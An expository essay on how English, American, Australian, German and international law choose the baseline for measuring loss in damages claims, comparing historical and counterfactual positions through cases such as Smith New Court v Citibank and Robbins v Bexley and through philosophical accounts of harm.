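# How the law sets the baseline for loss in tort and contract damages

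## The basic rule of compensatory damages

Damages are money that a court orders one party to pay another because of a legal wrong. Most awards are compensatory, meaning they cover only the loss the wrong caused. To find the loss, the court compares the present position of the claimant (the person who sues, called the plaintiff in the United States) with another position, called the baseline. Much of the law of damages consists of rules for choosing that baseline.

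The common law is the judge-made law that England, the United States, Australia and Canada share, at least in outline. It divides most private wrongs into torts and breaches of contract. A tort is a breach of a duty that people owe whether or not they agreed to it. Examples are carelessly driving into a pedestrian, trespass, libel and fraud. A breach of contract is a failure to keep a binding promise, such as a promise to deliver a machine by the first of June. Marks (2009), in *Symmetrical Use of Universal Damages Principles*, likewise distinguishes duties that the law imposes from duties that a person undertakes. The same statement can be both a tort and a breach of contract, as when a seller lies about the goods and promises in the contract that the lie is true.

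Besides awarding compensation, a court can order the defendant to stop (an injunction), award a token sum to record that the defendant infringed a right (nominal damages), or add money as punishment (punitive damages). Compensatory damages are by far the most common remedy in tort. Richard Hasen and Douglas Laycock, two American law professors, explain why in The ALI Adviser's *Project Spotlight*: most personal injuries happen suddenly and most frauds proceed in secret, so the victim seldom has enough warning to get an injunction. The court then has to award money in place of the position the victim has lost.

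The claimant must prove disputed facts on the balance of probabilities, meaning that the court must find them more likely than not. American courts call this standard the preponderance of the evidence, and Robertson (2009) notes that lawyers often express it as a likelihood above 50 per cent. The award is all or nothing. Suppose a lorry knocks down a wall that costs 1,000 to rebuild. If the court thinks it 55 per cent likely that the lorry was the defendant's, it awards 1,000, not 550. If it thinks this only 45 per cent likely, it awards nothing.

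The same standard generally applies to claims about what would have happened without the wrong, which nobody can observe. Some lawyers find this uncomfortable, but Teng (2026) replies in *Loss Counterfactuals* that judges routinely decide what two people said in an unrecorded conversation when those two are the only witnesses and they disagree. A finding about what they would have said is not obviously less reliable. The reply seems right as far as it goes, though Teng concedes that evidence about a hypothetical event can only be circumstantial.

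### The two classic rules

The standard formula for tort damages comes from a Scottish appeal, *Livingstone v Rawyards Coal Co* (1880). Livingstone owned about an acre and a half of land with miners' cottages on it. Neither he nor the company mining all round him knew that he also owned the coal underneath, and the company mined and sold it in good faith. The ground sank and the cottages cracked. According to Casemine's summary, *Livingstone v. Rawyards Coal Co*, the first judge awarded Livingstone the market price of the coal less the cost of working it. The judges on appeal gave him less, and the House of Lords, then the highest court, agreed with them. Livingstone could not profitably have mined so small a plot himself and could at most have charged the company a royalty. The court put that royalty at £171 7s 6d, so he received that sum and another £200 for the damage on the surface.

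Lord Blackburn stated the general rule that damages should, as nearly as possible, put the injured party "in the same position as he would have been in" without the wrong. But he added that a court may treat a wilful wrongdoer more harshly, and refuse allowances that it would make for someone who took coal by honest mistake.

The formula for contract is a generation older. In *Robinson v. Harman* (1848), Harman had agreed to lease Robinson a house in Croydon for twenty-one years at £110 a year. When Robinson's solicitor asked whether Harman had the power to grant the lease alone, Harman said that the property was his "out and out". But his father's will had left the house to trustees and given Harman only half the rent, for life. Robinson's legal expenses came to £15 12s 8d. Harman paid £25 into court and argued that this was more than he owed. But the house was worth considerably more than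 the agreed rent, and at the trial Robinson won a further £200 for the bargain he had lost.

The Court of Exchequer let the verdict stand. Baron Parke held that the claimant must be put, "so far as money can do it", in the same situation "as if the contract had been performed". This baseline gave Robinson £225 in all, whereas one in which the two men had never dealt with each other would have given him about £15. Parke acknowledged an exception from an older case, *Flureau v Thornhill*, under which a buyer of land recovered only expenses if the seller's title turned out to be bad. The exception did not protect Harman, because he had promised a valid lease without any title to support it.

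Both formulas describe the position the claimant would have been in. Teng observes that a rule meant to restore the past would more naturally refer to the claimant's position before the wrong. Some lawyers do put it that way, and H2O's *Damages*, a chapter of an online casebook, describes people as being restored to their position before the harm. The two positions are often the same, but not always. The Supreme Court of Canada calls the baseline the "original position", which also sounds like a reference to the past, but the passage from *Athey v. Leonati* in Alexi's *What is the test for placing a plaintiff in a different position* defines it as the position the claimant would have been in without the defendant's act.

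American lawyers use the phrase "rightful position". Marks traces it to a 1969 judgment whose author found it in a law student's published note. It now heads the second section of a new Restatement. A Restatement sets out the law on a subject as a series of rules with commentary, mainly for judges. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, writes them. Restatements are not legislation, and a court has to follow a rule in one only if it has adopted that rule as its own law. They are still very influential. The U.S. Chamber Institute for Legal Reform (2011), which is part of a business lobby, wrote that state appellate judges treat the Restatement of Torts as "gospel".

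On 18 May 2026, members of the American Law Institute approved the *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts: Remedies* (2026), which Hasen and Laycock had led since its launch in 2019. The official text has not yet been published, and until it is, the approved drafts count as the Institute's position. According to the Institute's listing, the drafts require the claimant to prove the fact of damage by a preponderance of the evidence and its amount with reasonable certainty. The new Restatement would also stop courts from relying on assumptions about race and sex when they estimate what an injured person would have earned, even where the statistics behind those assumptions are accurate. This rule limits what a court may include in the baseline, its picture of the person's life without the injury.

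### One false statement, two baselines

The tort and contract formulas look nearly identical and often produce the same sum, but they give different ones when the wrong is a false statement about something for sale.

Suppose a buyer pays 100 for a violin. The seller has told her that a certain maker built it, and the contract includes a warranty, or promise, that this is true. If that maker had built the violin, it would be worth 150. It is actually worth 60, and the seller knows that the maker did not build it.

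The buyer can sue for deceit, the tort of causing loss by a deliberate lie. The court then compares her position with the one she would be in if the seller hadn't lied. She would have kept her 100, but she has a violin worth 60, so her loss is 40. She can instead sue on the warranty, and the court then compares her position with the one she would be in if the promise had come true. Her violin would be worth 150 rather than 60, so her loss is 90.

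Let P be the price, V the real value and W the value as warranted. Damages for deceit are P − V and damages for breach of warranty are W − V. The difference, W − P, is the profit the buyer would have made if the warranty had been true. The figure of 40 also depends on whether she would have bought the violin had she known the truth. If she would have paid 100 for it anyway, the lie caused her no loss.

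The United States Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Smith v. Bolles* (1889). The buyer had paid $1.50 a share for stock that would have been worth $10 a share if the seller's description had been true. The trial judge told the jury that, if the stock was worthless, the buyer's loss was the value it would have had if the description had been true. The Supreme Court held that this was an error because the claim was for fraud, not breach of contract, so the question was what the buyer had lost "by being deceived into the purchase".

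*Holmes v Jones* (1907), a High Court of Australia case, concerned the sale of a cattle station for £15,000 after the sellers' agents had overstated the number of cattle. A jury awarded the buyers £2,802 10s, but they lost it in the High Court, partly because they had inspected the herd and negotiated afresh after the overstatement. During argument, Chief Justice Griffith remarked that even if the buyers proved deceit, damages would only put them in the position they would have been in without the contract. Justice Isaacs added that buyers who had made a profit on the whole deal could recover nothing unless there was also a breach of warranty.

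A New York case, *Cary v. Gruman* (1843), shows why a warranty matters to the damages. The judge gave two examples in which the price doesn't affect the amount. In one, a buyer pays 50 cents a bushel for wheat worth 75 cents that would have been worth a dollar if it were as good as the seller warranted. The buyer recovers 25 cents a bushel, despite having paid less than the wheat was worth. In the other, a horse with bad eyes is worth $50 and would be worth $100 if sound. The damages are $50, even if the buyer paid $200.

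| Sale | Price | Real value | Value if the statement were true | Deceit (P − V) | Warranty (W − V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The violin | 100 | 60 | 150 | 40 | 90 |
| Shares, *Smith v. Bolles* | $1.50 | 0 | $10 | $1.50 | $10 |
| Wheat, *Cary v. Gruman* | $0.50 | $0.75 | $1 | nothing | $0.25 |
| Horse at $200, *Cary v. Gruman* | $200 | $50 | $100 | $150 | $50 |

Many American courts have since moved away from the strict rule in *Smith v. Bolles*. Marks reports that they often let a fraud victim recover the contract measure, and the previous Restatement of Torts allowed it where the victim could prove the amount with reasonable certainty. The argument against the strict rule is that it favours liars. Under that rule, a seller who honestly but wrongly warrants the violin pays 90, while one who lies about it without giving a warranty pays 40.

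This argument has some force as a complaint about fairness between sellers, but only for good bargains, since the liar pays more in the case of the $200 horse. It also has little to do with what would have happened without the lie. An honest seller would have lost the sale, and the violin would still not have been worth 150.

English judges have kept the tort baseline for deceit but been severe in another way, by compensating even unforeseeable losses. The victim recovers the full price, less any benefits received, plus all damage that flows directly from the transaction. Vos (2022), in *Glossop Cartons and Print Ltd v. Contact (Print & Packaging) Ltd*, took these rules from an earlier House of Lords decision. Under them, the violin buyer recovers 100 less 60, and more if the purchase led directly to further losses.

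It would be a mistake to conclude that tort always has one baseline and contract another. Marks gives the example of a law firm that fires a young lawyer for threatening to report misconduct. The dismissal might be a tort, a breach of contract or a violation of a statute. In every case the wrong is the firing, the world without it is one in which the lawyer keeps the job, and the starting point is the same lost salary. The violin yields two figures because the lie and the broken promise are different wrongs, and taking away one leaves a different world from taking away the other. (Contract law has further baselines of its own, including one in which the parties never made the contract.)

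### Currency, comparator and measure

Teng analyses any loss by asking what the claimant has lost, compared with what, and how much money it is worth. He calls the answers the currency, the comparator and the measure. Lawyers writing about damages also call the comparator the baseline.

Courts must identify the currency first, because they cannot compare two worlds without knowing what to look for in them. They do not accept everything as a currency. In *McFarlane v Tayside Health Board*, which Teng cites, the House of Lords refused to treat the cost of bringing up a healthy child as a compensable loss. The measure comes last and is in a sense only practical, because the claimant has lost something whether or not anyone can price it. Some losses, such as mental distress, have no good price. If the loss is money, the question of how to measure it hardly arises.

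In the violin example, only the comparator changes with the claim the buyer brings. The currency is still her wealth, and the measure is still market value. In *Livingstone v Rawyards Coal Co*, the parties disagreed mainly about the measure. Nobody doubted that Livingstone had lost his coal, compared with a world in which the company had left it alone, but they disputed whether to price it as coal sold at market or as coal still in the ground. Even there, the measure was not perfectly separate from the comparator, because the lower price rested partly on what Livingstone could have done with the coal if he had kept it.

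The comparator can also reduce a loss to nothing. In Teng's example, A negligently destroys B's bicycle. If the bicycle was worth 300 and B would otherwise still have it, B has lost 300. But suppose that C, without any fault, would have destroyed it in the same way later that day. The damage and the bicycle's value are unchanged, but B would have had no bicycle by the evening whatever A did, and on that comparison has lost nothing.

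Teng calls the wreck a "candidate-loss", a detriment that counts as a loss only if the comparison shows B to be worse off. On his account, the comparator is usually what would really have happened, so A does not have to pay for the bicycle if A proves on the balance of probabilities that C would have destroyed it. But he allows for exceptions in which a legal rule fixes the imagined world regardless of the facts, and the bicycle may be one of them. Judges have sometimes said that the loss from damage to property crystallises when the damage occurs. On that view, what C would have done is irrelevant, and B recovers the 300.

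## The position before the wrong and the position but for the wrong

If a court awards B the 300 even though C would have wrecked the bicycle by the evening, it is in effect comparing B's present position with B's position that morning. The court is using a historical baseline, which is the claimant's position just before the wrong. A counterfactual baseline is the position the claimant would be in now if the defendant had not committed the wrong.

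Let H be the claimant's position just before the wrong, N the actual position now, and K the position the claimant would now be in without the wrong. The loss is H − N on a historical baseline and K − N on a counterfactual one. The two measures differ by K − H, the change that would have happened even without the wrong. As Teng points out, events after the wrong can change K but not H.

The word "restore" makes it easy to confuse the claimant's position before the wrong with the position but for the wrong. Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, quotes a New York judgment in which the aim of damages is to "restore" injured people to the position they would have occupied without the wrong. But a court cannot restore people to a position they have never been in, as when an injured apprentice would have become a qualified electrician. Perry thinks that English law is clearly counterfactual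 but concedes that American law is somewhat equivocal, since many jury instructions refer to the status quo ante, the position before the wrong.

English judges mix the two as well. In *Smith New Court Securities Ltd. v. Citibank N.A.* (1997), a House of Lords case about a fraudulent sale of shares, Lord Steyn wrote that damages should put the victim in the position he would have been in if nobody had lied to him. A page later he wrote that the court compares the victim's position before the lie with his position after relying on it.

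### Goods that change in value before the trial

Suppose the defendant carelessly burns down a warehouse, destroying a trader's goods then worth 100, and the case comes to trial two years later. The historical loss is 100, whatever has happened to prices since. If the trader would still have had the goods at trial, the counterfactual loss is what they would have been worth by then, whether that is 130 or 60. If the trader would have sold them for 110 a month after the fire, the counterfactual loss is 110 plus whatever that money would have earned, regardless of later prices.

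In practice the two baselines often produce the same award, because the trader can buy replacements. If she spends 100 on identical goods the day after the fire, then by the trial her goods are worth what they would have been without the fire, whether that is 130 or 60. Her loss is the 100 she spent, plus interest. So a rule that values the loss at the date of the wrong and adds interest may look historical but still give roughly the right award on a counterfactual baseline.

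The argument works only if the trader can buy replacements at once. The buyer's barristers in *Smith New Court* similarly argued that, for breach of contract, valuing the loss at the date of breach assumes that the victim knows of the breach immediately and can go straight to the market.

Courts have chosen different dates for this reason. In one case reported in the Estates Gazette, a house buyer sued his surveyors for missing serious defects. The trial judge awarded the cost of repairs at the date of the trial, but the buyer then sold the house unrepaired. The Court of Appeal instead awarded the difference between the price he had paid and what the house was worth when he bought it, with interest. In *Dodd Properties (Kent) Ltd and another v Canterbury City Council and others*, also reported there, repairs to a damaged building would have cost about £30,000 at 1978 prices and much less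 some years earlier. The owners had sensible reasons for putting off the work, and the Court of Appeal awarded them the 1978 figure.

### Feinberg's two conditions

Philosophers face the same choice when they define harm. Joel Feinberg, whose 1992 essay Perry discusses at length, distinguished two conditions. Under the worsening condition, A harms B only if B's interests are in a worse state than they were before A acted. Under the counterfactual condition, A harms B only if B's interests are in a worse state than they would be in if A had not acted as he did. Feinberg preferred the counterfactual condition, and he tested both on some odd cases.

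In one example, A wrongfully detains a model, so she misses the Miss America pageant, where she would have won a million dollars. Feinberg thought she was no worse off than before, so the worsening condition is not met. But she is a million dollars worse off than she would have been without the detention, so the counterfactual condition is met.

Feinberg then added a second gang to the example. A's gang abducts the model the day before the pageant, but if it hadn't, another gang working independently would have done so. She is now no worse off than she would have been without A's gang, and no worse off than she was before the abduction. Neither condition is met, yet Feinberg found it obvious that A's gang had harmed her. A test that requires only one of the two conditions therefore doesn't solve the problem.

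In the third case, a taxi driver taking a passenger to the airport carelessly hits another car. The passenger breaks a leg and misses his flight, and the plane crashes, killing everyone on board. The passenger is worse off than he was before the collision but much better off than he would have been without it.

Feinberg answered by looking at the interval between the collision and the plane crash. During those hours the passenger had a broken leg that he would not otherwise have had, so the driver harmed him. After the crash, the passenger still had a broken leg, but he would otherwise have been dead. Feinberg thought it just to make the driver pay for that period too, because only an unforeseeable fluke had cut the interval short.

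Perry finds this unconvincing, and I think most readers of the case would have to agree at least that nothing in the counterfactual condition limits the comparison to those few hours.

Even before the crash, a man with a broken leg in a taxi had a far better future than a man about to board that plane. Looking at the interval doesn't solve the case of the second gang either, because the model would have missed the pageant only after that gang had taken her.

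### Perry on harm and compensation

Perry concludes that a person is harmed only if something causes one of their interests to fall below its earlier level, though he doesn't think such a decline is sufficient for harm. The broken leg is such a decline, and he refuses to offset it against the passenger's survival because he doubts that all of a person's interests add up to a single total. He also thinks Feinberg misdescribed the model's case. Before the abduction she had the option of entering the pageant, and A took it away. In his view, losing that option left her worse off than before, whether or not another gang was waiting, and the missing million is a consequence of that loss.

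Perry's account also separates harming people from failing to benefit them. On a purely counterfactual account, a stranger who could have given someone 1,000 and didn't has left that person worse off than they might have been. (Liability for omissions raises the same difficulty.)

The hardest cases for Perry are injuries without any apparent decline. Suppose someone does something to a woman's body before she conceives that causes her child, who never had two arms, to be born with one. Or suppose someone prevents a sick person from recovering. Both look like harm, and the counterfactual condition explains why. Perry tentatively replies that a fetus has a natural potential to develop two arms and a body has a natural potential to heal, so interfering with either is a setback. He admits that this is "slippery ground", because one can describe almost any missed improvement as a lost potential.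 The reply is weak as it stands, because saying that a body has the potential to heal is largely a counterfactual claim about what would happen if nobody interfered.

In *What it means for an event to harm*, Zhou (2024) defends the historical view that an event harms people if it causes them to be worse off than they were before. Zhou relies on common-sense judgments about causes instead of any one theory of causation.

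If harm is measured against the claimant's earlier position, it might seem that compensation should be too. Perry accepts that a court could coherently use that baseline, and he thinks there is much to be said for it. He also rejects the objection that it would give a windfall to a claimant who would have suffered the damage anyway, because without some further reason, letting the wrongdoer keep the money is just as much a windfall.

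Perry's own reason for the counterfactual rule is modest. Damages are meant to make good a past harm, but no court can undo the past, so judges have to decide which considerations should affect the sum. One is whether the wrong left the claimant worse off than he or she would otherwise have been. Perry calls this "net-worseoffness" and treats it as an important factor that other considerations of justice can outweigh. He says he wishes he had a better answer. His argument shows how a person can suffer harm without having a claim to full compensation, but it doesn't establish why this factor should usually decide the amount.

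The case of the taxi passenger shows how Perry would use the other factors. Nobody proposes to put the passenger in the position he would have been in but for the wrong, since he would be dead. Perry thinks the passenger's survival is not a benefit that should reduce the damages, because it was pure coincidence. He compares it with a careless driver whose delay happens to leave a passenger under a tree just as it falls. The driver would not be liable for that coincidental harm, so a coincidental benefit should not reduce the damages a driver owes.

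### Teng's defence of the counterfactual rule

Teng gives three reasons for using what would really have happened. He mainly argues against counterfactuals that judges construct by rule, so his reasons don't all count equally against a historical baseline.

The first is truth. Teng argues that a statement that someone has suffered a loss describes reality, so the imagined world should be as close as possible to the one that would have existed. Part of that imagined world is real anyway, such as a general fall in prices that the wrong did not cause. But the appeal to truth is a weak objection to a historical baseline, because the position before the wrong was entirely real.

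His argument from causal reasoning is stronger. To find out what a wrong caused, one has to change the wrong and leave everything else as it would have been, much as in an experiment. If a wrong costs a gambler money that he would otherwise have lost at the tables, a court that imagines him as a careful saver will find a loss that the wrong did not cause. The historical baseline has a similar fault. When the price of the trader's goods falls from 100 to 60, it makes the defendant pay for a drop of 40 that the fire did not cause.

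Teng's third reason is fairness. A fixed assumption tends to favour one kind of party. For example, assuming that claimants never gamble would favour gamblers. A historical baseline is less one-sided, since it helps owners when prices fall and defendants when prices rise, but either way one party gains because the court ignores the evidence.

He also answers three objections. One is that nobody can prove what would have happened. He replies that this depends on the case. Anyone can say what would happen to a dropped pen, but it may be impossible to say whether a lawyer would still live in London if she had studied something else. The ordinary standard of proof deals with both kinds of case.

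A more serious objection is that there may be no fact about what the defendant would have done. The legal scholar Michael Pratt argues that no amount of evidence about the actual world can determine how a wrongdoer would have behaved if he had done his duty, so the court has to choose among the possible lawful courses on principle. Teng replies that courts work with probabilities, not certainties, and that no judge would know enough to calculate the result even if the laws of nature fixed every event in advance. This reply works well against general doubts about knowledge, but less well against Pratt's argument. If the defendant had several lawful options and the evidence favours none of them, the court still needs a way to choose, and Teng accepts that it may then need an assumption.

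The last objection is that a wrongdoer may escape paying by luck, because something unrelated would have caused the same damage. Teng answers that if claimants may rely on what would have happened without the wrong to prove a loss, defendants should be able to rely on it to disprove one. If the law ignored the unrelated cause, the claimant would simply benefit from the luck instead.

### Damaged property

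English courts come closest to a historical baseline when a defendant damages someone's property. *Coles v Hetherton* (2013), a Court of Appeal case, arose from thirteen minor road accidents. The innocent drivers' insurer had arranged repairs through a company in its own group, and the other drivers' insurers complained that this raised the bills by about 25 per cent.

The Court of Appeal held that an owner suffers the loss as soon as the collision damages the car. The loss is the fall in the car's value, and the reasonable cost of repair is normally just evidence of it. Later events are irrelevant, so the owner can recover even if the car is destroyed before anyone repairs it or a garage repairs it for free. The judges relied partly on *Burdis v Livsey* (2002), in which the owner never had to pay for the repairs because the credit agreement covering them was unenforceable. They also rejected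 the argument that owners must reduce the loss by finding a cheaper garage, because they considered the loss already complete.

The choice between these two positions can greatly affect damages, as in a case about a damaged fishing vessel. According to the judgment published by the National Archives, the owner later gave up the vessel under a government scheme to shrink the fishing fleet and received a grant of £1,119,000. The defendant argued that the owner would have received the same sum for an undamaged vessel. If so, the damage had cost the owner nothing in the end. Muckle LLP, an English law firm, reports that the judge treated the grant as irrelevant and awarded £435,000, the cost of repair.

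Teng observes that one can describe this rule either as a historical baseline or as a counterfactual that excludes certain later events. The two are the same at the moment of a collision, because the car's value just before it is also the value the car would have had without it. Since the court fixes the loss at that moment, it does not have to consider how the two baselines would differ later.

This keeps small claims simple, but the reasoning is somewhat circular. Later events are irrelevant only if the loss is defined as the immediate fall in value, and whether to define it that way is the point in dispute. The courts also do not treat every loss from the damage this way. A taxi owner who claims lost fares has to prove what the taxi would have earned on the road.

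### The valuation date in deceit

In older deceit cases, English courts valued what the victim had bought as of the date of purchase. *Smith New Court* shows how this rule can go wrong. In July 1989 a broker acting for Citibank invented rival bids to persuade Smith New Court, a share-trading firm, to buy about 28 million shares in Ferranti at 82¼p each. Without the lies, Smith would have offered no more than 78p, which Citibank would have refused.

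Nobody in the deal knew that a man named Guerin had already carried out a massive fraud on Ferranti. The fraud became public in September and the shares collapsed. Smith sold its holding in small lots between November and the following April, at prices from 49p down to 30p, and lost about £11.35 million. All three courts held Citibank liable but disagreed about how much value Smith had received.

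| Court | Value set against the price | Damages |
|---|---|---|
| Trial judge | 44p a share, the July price if the market had known about Guerin's fraud | £10,764,005 |
| Court of Appeal | 78p a share, the July market price | £1,196,010 |
| House of Lords | What Smith received when it sold | About £11.35 million, cut to £10,764,005 because Smith had not appealed against the judge's figure |

Lord Browne-Wilkinson said that the shares were "pregnant with disaster" when Smith bought them. He kept the general rule that the shares are valued at the purchase date, partly because it saves the court from working out what caused later changes in price. But he held that the rule should not apply where it would prevent full compensation. It usually would if the lie continues to influence the buyer, as when a buyer of gold-mining shares is waiting for the announcement of an invented find, or if the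 fraud locks the buyer into the purchase. Smith was locked in because it had paid too much to resell sensibly at once.

The result fits the counterfactual baseline well, since without the lies Smith would have kept its money and never owned the shares. But the House of Lords adopted that baseline only with limits. Lord Steyn discussed an old example of a man who buys a slow horse because the seller falsely says it has won a great race. The buyer recovers the whole price if the horse dies of a disease it already had, but only the difference between the price and the horse's real value at the time of sale if it dies of a disease it caught later. Yet in both cases, without the lie, he would have kept his money and never owned the horse.

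### German and international law

The German Civil Code adopts the counterfactual baseline in general terms. Under section 249, anyone liable for damages must bring about the state of affairs that would exist if the event creating the liability had not happened. The German verb *herstellen* means to produce or bring about, but it is usually translated as "restore", which could also mean a return to the position before the wrong. The owner of damaged property can claim the money needed to repair it without having it repaired. German law resembles *Coles v Hetherton* in this respect, except that the owner can recover value added tax on the repairs only if he or she has actually incurred it.

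In international law, the classic formula comes from the 1928 *Chorzów Factory* case between Germany and Poland. Poland had taken over a German-owned nitrate factory in Upper Silesia in 1922. The Permanent Court of International Justice held that reparation must, as far as possible, wipe out the consequences of the unlawful act and re-establish the situation that would probably have existed without it.

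The judges saw that this might require more than the factory's value on the day Poland took it. They asked experts to estimate that value, together with the profits or losses since then, and separately what the factory would now be worth if its owners had kept it. The two governments settled before the experts finished.

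## What the defendant would have done instead

Before a court can work out where the claimant would be without the wrong, it has to decide what the defendant would have done instead. In *Chorzów Factory*, the lawful alternative was easy to imagine, since Poland could have left the factory alone. It is often much harder to identify because the defendant had several lawful options. A council that neglected its trees could have cut them back a little or a lot, and a landlord who unlawfully evicted a tenant might have ended the lease lawfully two years later or sixteen.

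### Elimination and substitution

In a 1961 article that Teng discusses, the Welsh legal scholar Glanville Williams argued that courts should not ask what the defendant would have done instead. He favored elimination, in which the court removes the wrongful act from the sequence of events and puts nothing in its place, however likely it is that something else would have happened. Under the alternative, substitution, the court replaces the wrongful act with other conduct. Williams thought that substitution could lead to plainly wrong conclusions about what caused the harm.

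Teng replies that nobody can eliminate an act without substituting another. Someone who doesn't take the train to London does something else that morning. If a speeding driver hits a pedestrian and the court takes away the speeding, it will normally picture the same car going more slowly. That slower car is also invented, so this too is a substitution, though a cautious one. If the court may invent a slower car, Teng sees no principled reason to stop either side from proving that the driver would have taken a short flight instead.

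Elimination also fails to set a baseline when the claimant's own choices depended on the wrong. Suppose a financial adviser carelessly recommends a bad investment to a client who is considering several. The court can remove the bad advice, but it still has to decide what a competent adviser would have recommended and which investment the client would then have chosen.

Teng is surely right that a court must put something in place of the defendant's wrongful conduct. But it could still insist on the most cautious substitute available, as judges have sometimes roughly done, and this would preserve much of what Williams wanted.

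### What this defendant would really have done

The Court of Appeal's decision in *Robbins v London Borough of Bexley* (2013) shows how much can depend on a defendant's habits. Josephine Robbins owned a house in Kent about 30 metres from a row of poplars in a council park. The roots drew water out of the clay under her extension, which was damaged in the summers of 2003 and 2006. The council had known since early 1998 that the trees could do this. It apparently cut them back that year but did no more work on them until September 2006, although it ordered pruning in 2004 and again in 2005.

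By the standards of the time, the council would have done enough by cutting the branches back by 25 per cent every three or four years. But the trial judge also found that a cut of that size would have made no significant difference to how much water the trees took up. The council therefore argued that its breach had caused no damage, because the same damage would have occurred even if it had done the minimum required.

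The council lost because it tended to prune far more than it had to. Consultants who looked at the trees in 2005 found that they had once been cut very heavily. In September 2006, contractors told to take off 25 per cent removed every leaf-bearing shoot. The judge inferred that any earlier pruning would have been just as severe, and that it would have protected the house if done at the right time. Severe pruning helps for two years at most, so pruning in 2002 would probably have prevented the damage in 2003, but pruning in 2001 probably would not. The council's own papers described a four-year cycle, which, counted from 1998, put the next pruning in 2002. Mrs Robbins kept her award of £150,081.48.

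The council called the award a windfall, since it would have owed her nothing if it had pruned by 25 per cent and the house had cracked anyway. Lord Justice Moore-Bick found the argument attractive but rejected it, because the award reflected the loss that the breach had actually caused her.

The judges relied on *Bolitho*, a House of Lords case about a doctor who failed to attend a child with breathing difficulties. The child could have won by proving either that the doctor would have put a tube into his airway if she had come, even if good practice didn't require it, or that good practice did require it, whatever she would have done. The second route was open because a defendant cannot escape liability by proving that she would have committed a second wrong. The child failed on both points.

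The council preferred *Beary v Pall Mall Investments*, in which an adviser had carelessly failed to tell a client that he could buy an annuity, a product that pays a regular income. The client would have bought one only if the adviser had recommended it, and he argued that the adviser would have done so once the subject was raised. The judges refused to consider what the adviser would have recommended. In *Robbins*, the Court of Appeal explained that the adviser's breach was a failure to give one particular piece of information. The council's duty was to take reasonable steps, which could even have included building a concrete wall to stop the roots, so the court had to ask which steps the council would have taken.

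This distinction is rather weak, because the adviser also had a general duty to advise with reasonable skill and care, and a judge could have described the council's breach more narrowly, as a failure to prune by 25 per cent. Whether a court asks what the defendant would have done may therefore depend on how broadly it describes the duty.

### The minimum performance rule

If a contract allows several kinds of performance and the defendant provides none of them, English courts usually assume that the defendant would have provided the minimum the contract allowed. Lawyers call this the minimum performance rule.

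Lord Justice Scrutton illustrated the rule in 1933 with a lease for seven, fourteen or twenty-one years that the landlord wrongfully ends after five. The tenant can recover for only two more years, because the landlord could have ended the lease lawfully after seven. Suppose the lease is worth 1,000 a year to the tenant above the rent. The tenant recovers 2,000, even if the evidence shows that the landlord would probably have let the lease run for fourteen years, in which case the tenant has lost nine years, worth 9,000.

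In another example from Teng, a seller has to deliver 10, 20 or 30 kilograms of apples and delivers none. He has paid to have all his apples packed in 20-kilogram crates. If the buyer would have made a profit of 2 on each kilogram, she recovers 20 under the rule, although she would almost certainly have received a full crate and made 40. Delivering only 10 kilograms would have been more trouble for the seller, because he would have had to unpack a crate. So damages under the rule aren't necessarily based on what would have been easiest for the defendant.

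The usual defence of the rule is that the seller never promised more than 10 kilograms, so higher damages would enforce a promise he did not make. Michael Pratt objects that this confuses the scope of a promise with the remedy for breaking it. The promise determines whether the seller is in breach, and delivering 10 kilograms would not have been a breach. Once he has delivered nothing, the court must decide how much worse off the buyer is, and it can find that she has lost 20 kilograms without pretending that he promised her 20. Teng agrees, but Pratt would replace the rule with a legal principle that selects the defendant's lawful course, while Teng would have the parties prove what that course would have been.

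It can also be hard to tell when the rule applies. In *Durham Tees Valley Airport Ltd v Bmibaby Ltd* (2010), an airline had promised to operate two aircraft from the airport for ten years, but the contract did not make clear how many flights or passengers this meant. The Court of Appeal held that the rule did not apply because the promise was a single obligation of uncertain content, not a choice between fixed alternatives. The court therefore asked what the airline would actually have done.

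On this reasoning, a promise to deliver "10, 20 or 30 kilograms" falls under the rule, while a promise to deliver "some apples", or possibly even "between 10 and 30 kilograms", does not. Teng complains that this makes the result depend on drafting rather than substance. Since people usually do what suits them, he would have courts presume minimum performance, but only until someone proves otherwise. That seems a sensible compromise, because it would spare courts a long inquiry when nobody has evidence either way, while letting the tenant who could prove the fourteen years recover for them.

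### The smallest lawful change

Lord Leggatt proposed a more general test in *Rukhadze and others v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another* (2025), a UK Supreme Court case. The defendants had taken for themselves a business opportunity that belonged to the firms they worked for. All the judges held them liable for their profits, but the majority refused to consider what the defendants would have earned without the breach. Lord Leggatt, in a minority on this point, thought the court should consider it and explained how.

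The court first identifies the duty and the conduct that broke it. It then changes that conduct to "the minimum extent necessary" to comply, and asks what would have happened. In one example, a motorist driving at 40 mph in a 30 mph zone brakes too late and hits a pedestrian. If the claim is based on the speed limit, the court imagines the same car at 30 mph. If the claim is that the conditions made anything above 25 mph unsafe, it imagines the car at 25 mph. It does not imagine that the motorist stayed at home or took another road.

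Leaving those possibilities out keeps the comparison on the wrongful part of the conduct, which is the speeding. If the court imagined the motorist at home, the pedestrian would win even where the speeding made no difference because a car at 30 mph would have hit him just as hard.

But the smallest change may not be the most likely one. In *Rukhadze*, the trial judge found that without any breach the parties would most likely have agreed that the defendants would get half the profits. Lord Leggatt considered this irrelevant. The defendants were free to resign, so the smallest change was for them to resign as they had done but not pursue the opportunity. They would then have earned none of the profits.

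Teng would treat this test, too, as only a presumption. He adds that the smallest change is not always obvious, and *Robbins* is an example. If the smallest change from neglect is a 25 per cent cut, Mrs Robbins loses. If the smallest change is for the council to make sure that someone carries out its order, she wins, because the contractors would probably have cut far too much, as they did in 2006.

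### Changing the contract or the law

Some defendants had the power to change their own duty. In *British Gas Trading Ltd v Shell UK Ltd & Anor* (2020), Shell and Esso had agreed in 1988 to sell British Gas the output of two North Sea reservoirs. British Gas had to take or pay for a minimum amount each year, based on a daily quantity set under the contracts. The sellers had to maintain the capacity to deliver 130 per cent of that daily quantity. As the reservoirs declined, the sellers had a right, but no duty, to reduce the daily quantity by giving notice well in advance. They did so several times, most recently in October 2009.

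The market price later fell below the contract price, so British Gas was paying more for gas than it would have paid elsewhere. It argued that the sellers had failed to maintain the required capacity, though it had no complaint about deliveries, and that to comply they would have reduced the daily quantity. Norton Rose Fulbright's *British Gas Trading Limited v Shell UK Limited*, a law firm's summary, puts the claim at over £61 million up to the end of the 2017/18 contract year. This was the difference between the contract price and the market price on the gas that British Gas would not have had to take. The sellers replied that if they had maintained the promised capacity, British Gas would have bought the same gas at the same price.

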